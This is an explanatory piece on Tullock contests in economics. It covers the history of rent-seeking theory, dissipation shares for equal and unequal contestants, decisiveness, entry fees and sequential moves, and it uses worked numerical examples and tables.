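# Rent dissipation and total effort in many-player Tullock contests

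## What a Tullock contest is and how waste is measured

A Tullock contest is an economic model in which several parties use up resources to win a prize that only one of them can have, and each party's chance of winning depends on its share of their total effort. The American economist Gordon Tullock set it out in 1980 while studying the pursuit of political favours. Economists have since applied it more widely, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists election campaigns, lawsuits, wars, research grants and bids to host the Olympic Games. In many of these cases, the interesting question is how an extra contestant affects total effort and the loss to society, which need not rise together.

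### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do. Standard theory counted only the loss from sales that never happen because the price is too high. The extra money that the remaining customers pay was considered a transfer, and before Tullock, as Tollison (2012) notes, economists treated transfers as costless. Counted this way, the harm was tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls American estimates of 0.07 percent of national product in Arnold Harberger's 1954 study and 0.01 percent in a later one. These small estimates embarrassed economists, who had spent decades denouncing monopoly. Tullock (2008), in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, a reprint of the 1967 paper that started the field, opens with Robert Mundell's warning that somebody would soon conclude economics no longer mattered.

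The economist Harvey Leibenstein suggested that protected firms grow slack and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would give up so much money. In his example, a firm could earn a monopoly profit of 100 dollars if its competitors vanished, and it can drive them out by investing 99, so it invests. Its books then show a profit of one dollar, and a statistician concludes that the monopoly is harmless, although the firm has used 99 dollars' worth of resources to get it. Theft wastes resources in the same way. The stolen goods merely change hands, but the burglar's time and the householder's locks are used up.

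Two leading journals and a regional one rejected Tullock's paper. Two of them called it wrong, and the other called it already well known. The *Western Economic Journal*, then obscure, published it in 1967. Seven years later Anne Krueger, apparently without having seen Tullock's paper, reached essentially the same theory by studying import licences in India and Turkey. A licence let a firm buy at the low world price and sell at the high domestic one, so firms put resources into getting licences. Krueger called this rent seeking, and the name came into general use. A "rent" in this sense is income that a competitive market would not provide, and it is the prize of the contest.

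In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a 1974 working paper published the next year, Richard Posner assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from getting one is zero, and that the costs of getting one are constant. Under those assumptions, the resources spent seeking a monopoly equal its whole value. Posner reworked Harberger's estimate on this basis, and the loss rose from 0.1 percent of national product to about 3.4 percent. He did not trust the result, because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high profit rates, and a firm that has spent money to get its monopoly shows only ordinary profits.

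Still, nearly all of that jump comes from one assumption, that rivals waste a dollar for every dollar they compete for. Economists call this full rent dissipation. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison point out in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that Krueger, Posner and Tullock (in his 1967 paper) all assumed it. The assumption is convenient because spending on influence is mostly invisible, and if dissipation is complete, one can infer the waste from the value of the prize, as Hillman and Long (2017) observe in *Rent Seeking*. Tullock came to doubt it, partly because he saw much less spending on political favours than it implied, a discrepancy others later named the Tullock paradox. In *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a reprint of his 1980 chapter, Tullock (2008) calls full dissipation "not necessarily true" because average cost and marginal cost can differ.

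### The raffle

The raffle is the place where most people meet Tullock's rule in ordinary life, as Chowdhury and colleagues remark. Tickets cost one dollar each, one ticket wins 100 dollars, and the losers get nothing back. The *prize*, $V$, is the 100 dollars. A contestant's *spending*, $x_i$, is what it pays for tickets. The *success function* is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning, and here a contestant's chance is simply its share of the tickets. Its expected payoff is the prize times that chance, minus the spending:

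$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n} - x_i$$

The formula treats contestants as risk neutral: a sure 25 dollars and a one-in-four chance of 100 are worth the same to them.

Suppose the other players hold 30 tickets between them. A contestant who buys 10 has a quarter of the tickets and an expected payoff of 25 − 10 = 15 dollars. With 25 tickets, the expected payoff rises to about 20.45. With 30, it falls to 20, because each further ticket now costs more than it adds to expected winnings.

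But the others are making the same calculation, so their 30 tickets will not stay put. The standard way to close the loop is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two contestants. If one of them spends $x$, the other's best reply is $\sqrt{100x} - x$. The best reply to 4 dollars is 16, to 25 dollars it is 25, to 49 it is 21, and to 100 or more it is nothing at all. So a contestant answers a weak challenge by spending more and a strong one by spending less, and this hump in the reply is a large part of why adding a rival has no single obvious effect. The two contestants' replies agree at 25 each. (Both spending nothing is no equilibrium, since a single ticket would then take the whole prize.)

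Together they spend 50 dollars on a prize of 100. Total spending divided by the value of the prize is the *dissipation share*, here one half. Posner's condition, that the last dollar spent brings in a dollar, holds here. The 25th ticket adds about 1.02 dollars of expected winnings, and a 26th would add about 0.98. Because the earlier tickets add more than the last one, each contestant expects to win 50 dollars from 25 dollars of tickets, an expected profit of 25 dollars. Equal contestants together spend a larger share of the prize as their number grows, but they spend nearly all of it only when there are many of them.

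Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, describe equilibria in which contestants' total spending is much less or much more than the prize. In a strict Nash equilibrium, however, expected total spending cannot exceed the prize. The contestants' chances of winning add up to one, so their expected payoffs add up to the prize minus expected total spending. That sum cannot be negative, because anyone facing an expected loss would do better by staying out and getting zero. Hillman and Long likewise attribute spending above this limit to emotion or some other departure from rational play.

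### How much a lead counts

Tullock's formula also raises each contestant's effort to a power $r$ before taking shares. This exponent, the contest's *decisiveness*, sets how much a lead in effort improves the chance of winning. If one of two contestants makes twice the effort of the other, its chance of winning is 50% at $r = 0$, where effort makes no difference, about 59% at $r = 0.5$, about 67% at $r = 1$ (the plain raffle), and 80% at $r = 2$.

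As $r$ tends to infinity, the raffle becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. No fixed bid is safe, because a rival can top it by a cent, so contestants have to randomise. Hillman and Samet found the equilibrium for equal contestants in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. Two rivals for 100 dollars each pick an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Each spends 50 on average, so the pair spend 100 on average, though in any one play the sum might be 30 or 170. With three rivals, each spends about 33 on average and the expected total is still 100. Adding a contestant to this auction spreads the same expected total over more people, whereas adding one to a raffle among equals raises the total.

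Many rules could turn effort into chances of winning, but only Tullock's formula satisfies a set of axioms, due to Stergios Skaperdas, that Corchón sets out. Most of the axioms are mild: more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning, and chances do not depend on contestants' names or on whether effort is counted in dollars or cents. The contentious axiom is that the relative chances of any two contestants do not depend on who else competes. If one contestant holds 20 tickets and another holds 10, the first is twice as likely to win as the second. This remains true after a third person buys 10 tickets, because the newcomer reduces both of their chances by the same proportion.

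Real rivals sometimes specialise in beating one particular opponent, which a Tullock contest cannot represent. Corchón gives an example from sport. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always takes four points from Team 2, which takes one in return, and Team 2 always beats Team 3 twice. Half the time Team 3 beats Team 1 twice, and Team 2 finishes first with seven points. The other half, Team 1 beats Team 3 twice and finishes first. Team 1 therefore wins the league half the time, but would always win if Team 3 were removed.

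### Spending and effective effort

In the raffle a dollar buys everyone the same thing. In most rivalries it does not: one law firm gets more out of an hour than another, and one laboratory more out of a machine. So it helps to separate spending from *effective effort*, $y_i$, which is what the spending produces towards winning. A contestant's *unit cost*, $c_i$, is what one unit of effective effort costs it, so that $x_i = c_i y_i$, and a strong contestant is one with a low unit cost. The full payoff is

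$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{y_i^{\,r}}{y_1^{\,r} + \dots + y_n^{\,r}} - c_i\,y_i$$

There are now two totals, total spending $X$ and total effective effort $Y$. $X$ measures the resources a rivalry used up, and $Y$ measures how much lobbying or weaponry those resources produced. Cornes and Hartley (2001) make the same distinction in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, though they call spending "effort" and effective effort "input", and they stress that dissipation concerns $X$.

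Total spending and total effective effort can move in opposite directions. When the two equal contestants each have a unit cost of 1 and spend 25, with $r = 1$, both totals are 50. Suppose contestant B then finds a method that halves its unit cost. If both kept spending 25, A would have 25 units of effective effort and B would have 50. The last dollar would then bring each of them only about 89 cents of expected winnings, down from a full dollar, so both cut back. They settle at about 22.2 dollars each, which gives A 22.2 units and B 44.4, and B now wins two times in three. Total spending falls to about 44.4, while total effective effort rises to about 66.7.

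| | Both at unit cost 1 | B's unit cost halved |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by A | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spending by B | 25 | 22.2 |
| Total spending $X$ | 50 | 44.4 |
| Total effective effort $Y$ | 50 | 66.7 |
| Dissipation share $X/V$ | 0.50 | 0.44 |

B's dollars buy more, which pushes $Y$ up. The contest has also become lopsided, so an extra dollar shifts the odds less than it would in a close contest, which pulls $X$ down. Whether the rivalry "intensified" depends on which row one reads.

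Much of the literature models strength in another way, and the choice affects $X$. Hillman and Long let contestants' valuations of the prize differ instead of their unit costs. A contestant who values the prize at 200 and pays 1 per unit makes the same effective effort as one who values it at 100 and pays 0.5 per unit, because the first payoff is twice the second. But the first contestant spends 44.4 dollars, while the second spends 22.2. Theorems about "total effort" under unequal valuations therefore do not carry over unchanged to total spending under unequal costs.

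The dissipation share also fails to measure how much is spent in total. If the prize doubles in any of these examples, every contestant doubles its spending, so the resources used up double while the share stays the same.

### What the model leaves out

In Tullock's model, contestants choose their spending once and simultaneously, and a random draw then picks the winner. They cannot ease off when a rival falls behind, and extra effort does not end the contest sooner. Cornes and Hartley mention a variant by Avinash Dixit in which one contestant can commit first. Corchón cites work that derives Tullock's rule from models of innovation tournaments and patent races, so under particular assumptions the formula can also describe a race that unfolds over time. That is a reason to take the formula seriously for races, though the derivations cover only some versions of the rule.

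The basic version also has no learning. Each contestant knows from the start what the prize is worth to every rival and how well each one turns money into effort. Spending today does not lower the cost of effort tomorrow, and contestants do not pick up their rivals' methods. Unit costs are given, so to study a change in them one has to change them by hand, as in the example of contestant B, and compare the equilibria before and after.

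The model assumes that effort creates nothing, and of its simplifications this one matters most for the word "waste". The prize is the same size however hard the contestants work, which fits a fight over an import licence but fits a research race badly. Corchón uses a more general prize that grows with the contestants' combined effort, and separates contests that produce nothing of value to society from those that produce something useful. A planner who cares about social welfare would stop many of the former, such as a fight over monopoly rights, and might well subsidise the latter, including research and development. A dissipation share of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the prize has been wasted in a fight over monopoly rights, but in a research race some of that spending paid for the research.

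## Theory: equal contestants and the effect of their number

Two equal contestants in the 100-dollar raffle spend 25 dollars each. The general case has $n$ equal contestants and an unspecified decisiveness $r$. Each contestant pays one dollar per unit of effort, so its spending equals its effective effort. Contestant $i$'s expected payoff is $V\,p_i - x_i$, where $V$ is the value of the prize, $p_i$ is the contestant's chance of winning under Tullock's formula, and $x_i$ is its spending.

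Suppose contestant $i$ spends a little more while the others stand still. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by $r\,p_i(1-p_i)/x_i$, the derivative of $p_i$. At a best reply that gain, times the prize, just covers the dollar:

$$V\,\frac{r\,p_i(1-p_i)}{x_i} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i = r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,V$$

Equal contestants who spend equal amounts each win with probability $1/n$. Substituting that for $p_i$ gives individual spending $x$ and total spending $X$:

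$$x = \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}\,V, \qquad X = n\,x = \frac{r(n-1)}{n}\,V$$

The factor $1-p_i$ lowers total effort most in small groups, because a new ticket makes every existing ticket slightly less likely to win, including the buyer's own. Half of the tickets that lose value belong to the buyer when there are two contestants, but only a tenth do when there are ten, so the buyer has less reason to hold back in a larger group. In the plain raffle, the dissipation share equals the fraction of tickets held by rivals, $(n-1)/n$. Cornes and Hartley (2002) prove in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that such a contest has only one equilibrium, at least when $r$ is 1 or less, so equal contestants must spend equal amounts.

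For a prize of 100 dollars and $r = 1$:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain | The next contestant adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column comes from subtracting the total for $n$ contestants from the total for $n+1$:

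$$\frac{n}{n+1}V - \frac{n-1}{n}V = \frac{V}{n(n+1)}$$

Total spending rises by far the most when a second contestant joins the first. A lone contestant can win with a single cheap ticket, so total spending goes from almost nothing to 50 dollars. Each later entrant adds much less, because the others offset a growing share of its spending by cutting their own. When a third contestant joins two, it spends 22.2 dollars and the incumbents cut back by 2.8 each, so the total rises by 16.7. When an eleventh joins ten, it spends about 8.3 dollars and the incumbents cut back by a combined 7.4, so the total rises by 0.9.

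The ratio $(n-1)/n$ also appears outside the raffle. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies tournaments in which candidates take costly actions to show their ability, as students do when they collect qualifications. With one prize and abilities spread evenly over a range, the candidates waste exactly $(n-1)/n$ of the value at stake. The exact ratio depends on those assumptions, but the model shows more generally that more competitors raise the waste and more prizes lower it.

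### When a small lead counts for a lot

The formula cannot hold for every $r$. With $r = 3$, $n = 2$ and a prize of 100 dollars, it gives 75 dollars each, or 150 dollars in total. Each contestant would expect to win 50 dollars and spend 75, and would do better to spend nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, trace the mistake to the calculus. Setting the derivative to zero finds an amount that beats all nearby amounts, but it does not check the option of spending zero. In a 1989 experiment, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt took 150 percent as the prediction for $r = 3$, and their subjects spent 84 percent of the prize. Because the prediction was not an equilibrium, the gap was not the large failure of the theory that it appeared to be.

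With the formula's spending, each contestant expects $\frac{V}{n^2}\,[\,n - r(n-1)\,]$, and this is negative unless

$$r \le \frac{n}{n-1}$$

The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of contestants grows. At the limit, total spending equals the prize and each contestant expects to break even.

Beyond the limit, there is no equilibrium in which equal contestants all spend the same fixed amount. If two contestants each spent 75 dollars, either would do better by dropping out. If one dropped out, the other would cut its spending to a few cents, and then the first would want to come back. An equilibrium must instead use *mixed strategies*, in which each contestant picks its spending at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its strategy. Baye and colleagues showed that two equal contestants always have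 such an equilibrium when $r$ is above 2, and that it dissipates the whole prize on average if they can spend any amount.

The form of this random choice remained unclear for another two decades. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, found that the contestants choose among infinitely many separate amounts, which crowd together towards zero, rather than from a continuous range as in an all-pay auction. For $r = 3$ and a prize of 100, each contestant in his numerical solution spends about 60 dollars 79 percent of the time, 14 dollars 14 percent of the time, 5 dollars 4 percent of the time, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. Ewerhart attributes the gaps to the disadvantage of being "halfhearted". Thirty dollars is too little to compete with a rival who spends 60, and more than a contestant needs to beat one who spends 5.

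With these figures, total spending can exceed the prize in a given play but not in expectation. Each contestant spends 50 dollars on average, so the pair spend 100. The chance that both choose 60 dollars is about 0.79 × 0.79, or 63 percent, and in those plays they spend 120 dollars on a prize of 100. In the other 37 percent, at least one of them chooses a small amount, and the total falls well short of the prize. When $r$ is just above 2, spending exceeds the prize in nearly every play, but by very little.

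In the all-pay auction, two equal contestants overspend 50% of the time, and this frequency falls to 44% as the number of contestants grows to infinity (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999, *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*). Average total effort stays at 100, so with many contestants overspending is slightly less frequent but larger when it happens.

The average total also stays at 100 dollars, and everyone's expected gain at zero, whichever equilibrium the contestants play. With three or more contestants there are many equilibria, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, describe the whole set. In one equilibrium, three contestants all randomise in the same way, and each spends 25 dollars or less half of the time. At the other extreme, one always spends nothing and the other two compete with each other. Between these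 are equilibria in which the third contestant sometimes spends nothing.

At intermediate values of $r$, total spending depends on which equilibrium the contestants play. With three equal contestants and $r = 1.6$, just above the limit of 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which two contestants spend 40 dollars each and the third stays out. The third would lose money by spending any positive amount, and neither of the other two can gain by changing their spending. Total spending is then 80 dollars for certain, whereas it averages 100 in the equilibrium where all three randomise in the same way. The theory does not determine which of the two equilibria the contestants will reach.

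These results are consistent with the rule that expected spending cannot exceed the prize. Whatever part of the prize contestants do not spend is their expected gain. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the organiser's choice of contest. An organiser who wants as much effort as possible should choose the contest that leaves contestants the smallest expected gain, and any $r$ of 2 or more leaves equal contestants none. The rule assumes that contestants care only about their own gains. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* suggests that it can fail when survival depends on relative performance, because a contestant can then come out ahead by losing money as long as its rivals lose more.

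### When effort gets more expensive

So far each extra unit of effort has cost as much as the last. Often it costs more, because a lobbyist calls on the most receptive officials first, or a laboratory hires the best available people before the rest. Suppose that $y$ units of effort cost $c\,y^{g}$ with $g$ above 1, and that chances of winning are simple shares of effort. A best reply again balances the last unit's gain against its cost:

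$$V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2\,y} = c\,g\,y^{\,g-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\,y^{g} = \frac{1}{g}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

Together, the $n$ contestants dissipate a share $\frac{1}{g}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}$ of the prize. If costs rise with the square of effort ($g = 2$), two contestants spend 25 percent of the prize, ten spend 45 percent, and any larger number always spends less than half. Each contestant's last unit of effort only breaks even, but the earlier units cost less and earn a surplus, which contestants keep however many rivals they face.

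A contest with decisiveness $r$ and cost exponent $g$ has the same spending as one with decisiveness $r/g$ and linear costs. Lahkar and Sultana (2023), in *Rent dissipation in large population Tullock contests*, find that contestants in very large contests spend a share $r/g$ of the prize, even when they differ in strength. They treat the contestants as a continuous mass, and Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, object that the "chances of winning" in such models can exceed one. The objection is fair, but Lahkar and Sultana also solved finite contests numerically. With $r = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, six contestants of three different strengths spent about 40 percent of the prize, and 150 contestants spent just under the continuous model's limit of 50 percent.

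A more serious weakness of the cap is that it holds for a large field only if the first units of effort cost almost nothing. With many rivals, each contestant makes only a small effort, so the total depends on the cost of small efforts. Under $c\,y^{g}$ the first units are almost free. Suppose instead that $y$ units cost $y + y^2/20$ dollars, so that the first units cost about a dollar each and later ones more. Two contestants then spend about 37 percent of a 100-dollar prize, ten spend 74 percent, and a hundred spend 95 percent. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that if the first dollars have a finite return, spending by equal contestants approaches the whole prize as their number grows, however steeply the returns fall later.

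### Paying to take part

The calculations above take the number of contestants as given. In practice, contestants choose whether to enter, and entering often costs money, for example for a feasibility study, a licence, a legal team or a building. Cornes and Hartley add a non-refundable fee that each entrant pays before the contest. Potential contestants decide in turn whether to pay it, each knowing how many have already entered.

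In the plain raffle each of $n$ contestants gains $V/n^2$ before the fee, so people keep entering until one more would push that gain below the fee. For a prize of 100 dollars:

| Fee | Entrants | Spent in the contest | Spent on fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| 12 | 2 | 50 | 24 | 74 |
| 11 | 3 | 66.7 | 33 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| 0.24 | 20 | 95 | 4.8 | 99.8 |

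Two contestants who each buy 25 dollars of tickets for a 100-dollar prize spend half its value. If each also pays a 24-dollar entry fee, which keeps other contestants out, their total spending rises to 98 dollars. Counting only tickets therefore understates how much of the prize is used up. Cornes and Hartley calculate that four entrants in a raffle who spend 75 percent of the prize on tickets must have used up at least 91 percent once fees are included.

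Waste also does not change smoothly with the fee. As the fee falls from 24 dollars to 12, the same two contestants enter and total waste drops by 24 dollars. At 11 dollars, a third contestant finds it worthwhile to enter, and the three together use up nearly the whole prize. Total waste rises by about 26 dollars, rather than the 17 implied by the first table, because the third contestant also pays a fee.

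Small fees matter most when effort has diminishing returns. If $r = 0.5$ and the prize is 100 dollars, a hundred contestants spend a total of only 49.50 dollars on effort, which leaves each an expected gain of about 50 cents. With an entry fee of 50 cents, a hundred people therefore enter, and they spend another 50 dollars on fees. Lowering the fee does not help, because proportionally more people enter. As the fee approaches zero, total spending on fees and effort approaches the full value of the prize. Diminishing returns therefore keep total spending well below the prize only if something other than the entry fee limits the number of contestants.

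The calculations above treat the fee as waste, which is right when it pays for a feasibility study or a specialised building that has no other use. A fee paid to the organiser is a transfer, so in that case the contest column alone measures the loss.

### Moving in turn

Contestants often see what earlier ones have spent before they decide. In a raffle with two equal contestants, this does not change what either spends. If the first spends $x$, the second replies with $\sqrt{100x} - x$, which makes the total $\sqrt{100x}$. The first contestant's expected profit is therefore $10\sqrt{x} - x$, which is largest at 25 dollars, the same amount as before. This is because the second's reply is largest when the first spends 25 dollars, so a slightly higher or lower bid by the first barely changes it.

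Three contestants who move one after another spend more in total than three who move simultaneously. The direct calculation soon becomes unmanageable as contestants are added. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar 2018) avoids this by working backwards from the final total spending $X$, with all amounts measured in units of the prize.

1. The last contestant turns an existing total of $X_2$ into $\sqrt{X_2}$. So if the final total is $X$, the first two must have spent $X^2$ between them.
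2. The second contestant in effect chooses $X$. It spends $X^2 - x_1$, and each unit spent brings a net gain of $1/X - 1$. The best choice of $X$ satisfies $x_1 = X^2(2X-1)$.
3. The first contestant chooses $X$ to maximise $X^2(2X-1)(1/X - 1)$, which gives $6X^2 - 6X + 1 = 0$ and $X = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.789$.

When three contestants move one after another for a prize of 100 dollars, they spend about 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 dollars, or 78.9 in total. Three contestants who move at the same time spend 66.7 in total, and four spend 75. The first of the three sequential movers has the highest expected gain, 9.6 dollars, but its expected gain would be 11.1 if all three moved at the same time.

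Early movers spend extra because this discourages later ones. Once total spending exceeds half the prize, a contestant who sees more of it responds by spending less. Later movers cut their spending by less than the early mover adds, so the total rises. (If they cut it dollar for dollar, the early mover could improve its chance of winning without raising the total, and would keep adding more.) Hinnosaar proves that with three or more contestants, any additional disclosure of earlier spending raises the total. Five contestants moving in turn spend more in total than 24 moving at once, and 14 moving in turn spend more than 16,000 moving at once. He concludes that organisers should hide spending in contests where effort is wasteful, such as lobbying, and publish it where effort may be useful, as in research.

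The number of contestants alone does not determine the dissipation share, which also depends on how much contestants can see of their rivals' spending. This makes the Tullock paradox harder to explain, because real lobbyists can often see some of what their rivals are doing, and in this model that should bring spending closer to the full prize. The result assumes that each contestant spends only once. An early mover who could add more later would have less reason to spend heavily at the start.

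When the same contestants meet repeatedly, seeing the score can lower effort instead. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, model two equal rivals who fight a series of battles, as in a best-of-seven final or a patent dispute across several courts. An early win, even a lucky one, makes the rest of the contest lopsided, so the loser reduces its effort and the winner can ease off. In a best-of-several series, or a tug-of-war that one side wins by getting far enough ahead, total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however long the contest runs. It approaches the full prize only when leads remain easy to overturn, for instance when a contestant must win many battles in a row and a single loss sends the leader back to the start.

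## Theory: unequal contestants and who takes part

When contestants are equal, one equation gives everyone's spending, but when their unit costs differ, each contestant has its own equation, which includes everyone else's effort. Some contestants may also do best to spend nothing, so one does not know at the start which equations apply. Cornes and Hartley avoid these difficulties by working with a single unknown, total effective effort $Y$.

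### The share function

Take the plain raffle ($r = 1$), where a contestant's chance of winning is its share of $Y$. One more unit of effective effort raises a contestant's chance $p_i$ by $(1-p_i)/Y$ and costs it $c_i$. As with equal contestants, that gain, times the prize, just covers the cost at a best reply:

$$V\,\frac{1-p_i}{Y} = c_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i = 1 - \frac{c_i\,Y}{V}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the contestant spends nothing and has no chance of winning. Cornes and Hartley call this the *share function*. It gives the fraction of total effort $Y$, including the contestant's own, that the contestant contributes when it responds optimally to the others. With a prize of 100 dollars, a contestant with a unit cost of 1 has an 80 percent share when $Y$ is 20, a 50 percent share when $Y$ is 50, and no share once $Y$ reaches 100. A contestant with a unit cost of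 2 has no share once $Y$ reaches 50.

Somebody always wins, so in equilibrium the shares must add up to one. For two contestants with a unit cost of 1, this means $2(1 - Y/100) = 1$, which gives $Y = 50$, or 25 dollars each.

The method also shows why there is only one equilibrium. The usual proofs fail because best replies rise and then fall as rivals spend more, but the share function only falls as $Y$ grows. When $Y$ is close to zero, every share is close to one, so the shares of two or more contestants add up to more than one. As $Y$ grows, the sum falls continuously, reaching zero when even the strongest contestant would give up. It therefore equals one at exactly one value of $Y$, which determines everyone's share and effort. Randomising adds no further equilibria, according to *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, which extends the result to many contests where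 rivals are unsure what the prize is worth to one another.

### The participation threshold

Suppose $m$ contestants are active, meaning that they spend a positive amount. Their shares add up to $m - Y(c_1 + \dots + c_m)/V$. Setting this equal to one gives

$$Y = \frac{(m-1)\,V}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}$$

*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solves the Tullock contest for any number of rivals who differ in ability or in how much they value the prize. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) shows that when rivals differ in both, who takes part depends only on the ratio of each contestant's unit cost to its valuation.

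A contestant stays out when its unit cost is at or above $V/Y$, the *participation threshold*. Its first unit of effort adds $1/Y$ to its chance of winning, which is worth $V/Y$ dollars. Each later unit is worth less because it also dilutes the contestant's earlier units, so if the first unit loses money, the rest do too.

Now take two leaders with a unit cost of 1 each and a prize of 100 dollars. Between them they produce 50 units of effective effort, so the first unit of a newcomer's effort is worth 100/50 = 2 dollars. A third contestant is active only if its unit cost is below 2:

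| Third contestant's unit cost | Its chance of winning | Each leader's chance | It spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 22.2 |
| 1.25 | 23.1% | 38.5% | 17.8 |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 12.2 |
| 1.75 | 6.7% | 46.7% | 6.2 |
| 2 or more | 0% | 50% | 0 |

An active third contestant always raises total effective effort, though what it does to total spending depends on its strength.

Substituting the formula for $Y$ into $V/Y$ gives the threshold as $(c_1 + \dots + c_m)/(m-1)$, which does not depend on the prize. Doubling the prize to 200 dollars doubles everybody's effort, but the third contestant still takes part only if their unit cost is below 2. A bigger prize brings in weaker rivals only if something else changes, for example if they value the prize more than the leaders do, or if the bigger prize now covers a fixed entry fee.

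The threshold is also $m/(m-1)$ times the average unit cost of the active contestants, so it moves closer to that average as $m$ grows. A newcomer facing two active rivals will take part if its unit cost is less than twice their average, but one facing ten will take part only if its cost is less than about 11 percent above their average.

### Finding the active contestants

We can find out who is active by adding contestants one at a time, from the lowest unit cost to the highest. Suppose there are five, with unit costs of 1, 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.

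1. Start with the two cheapest. The threshold is (1 + 1)/1 = 2.
2. The next contestant's unit cost is 1.5, which is below 2, so it joins. The threshold falls to (1 + 1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75.
3. The next one has a unit cost of 1.8, which is above 1.75, so it spends nothing. The contestant at 3 is weaker still and also stays out.

The total is then 200/3.5, or about 57.1 units. The contestant at 1.8 would have been active against the two leaders alone, but taking part is unprofitable once the contestant at 1.5 has joined, which is why the order matters. Nobody who has joined has to leave later, because each new threshold is a weighted average of the old threshold and the newcomer's unit cost. It therefore stays above the unit costs of the newcomer and everyone who joined earlier.

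At least two contestants are always active, as Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*. A lone contestant would spend as little as possible, so almost any rival could profit by entering. Even a rival with a unit cost of 50 takes part against a single leader with a unit cost of 1. The rival wins about 2 percent of the time, and each of them spends about 1.92 dollars. With a second leader whose unit cost is also 1, a rival takes part only if its unit cost is below 2, so the rival with a unit cost of 50 stays out.

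A contestant who would be idle in one contest may be active in another when there are several to choose from. Thach and colleagues study this on crowdsourcing platforms, where clients post problems and workers compete to solve them. In the simplest version of their model, each worker enters one contest and values every contest equally. If the workers choose in order of strength, each picking the best contest given the choices already made, no worker would gain by switching afterward. For example, suppose there are two 100-dollar contests and three workers with unit costs of 1, 1 and 3. If all three were in a single contest, the third worker would spend nothing. With two contests, the two stronger workers enter different ones, and the third joins either of them, wins a quarter of the time and expects to gain 6.25 dollars.

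Rivals under common control can lower the threshold. Díaz-García and colleagues consider a coordinator that cannot order its subordinates to spend but can choose each one's reward for winning, as long as the rewards it pays equal its winnings on average. Suppose it has two subordinates, with unit costs of 1 and 4. If each would receive 100 dollars for winning, the threshold for an outside rival is 5. If the coordinator instead gives the weak subordinate more reason to compete, by promising it 150 dollars and the strong one 75, the threshold falls to 4. An outsider with a unit cost of 4.5 would compete in the first case and give up in the second. The coordinator still pays out 100 dollars on average, because the strong subordinate wins two times in three.

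### How much of the prize unequal contestants spend

In a raffle among equals, a contestant at its best reply spends $V p_i(1-p_i)$. The same holds when unit costs differ, because the share function makes $c_i Y$ equal to $V(1-p_i)$. Adding this up over all contestants gives the dissipation share:

$$\frac{X}{V} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

In the equilibrium of a plain raffle, contestants together spend a share of the prize equal to one minus the sum of their squared chances of winning, so it can be calculated without knowing their unit costs. If three contestants have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, they spend 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 54 percent of the prize. The sum of squared chances is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The more concentrated the chances of winning, the less the contestants spend.

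For $m$ active contestants, the sum of the squared chances of winning is smallest when every chance equals $1/m$, and that minimum is $1/m$. This gives the first of two theorems by Cornes and Hartley, which states that the dissipation share with $m$ active contestants is at most $(m-1)/m$ and reaches that bound only if they are all equal. A contest with a hundred registered entrants but only two active ones therefore dissipates at most half the prize.

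The other theorem concerns how many strong contestants it takes to make weaker ones quit. Let $a$ stand for a contestant's effectiveness, which is the effective effort it gets per dollar, or one divided by its unit cost. If the strongest type has effectiveness $a_1$ and the next type $a_2$, only the strongest type is active once its number exceeds

$$\frac{a_1}{a_1 - a_2}$$

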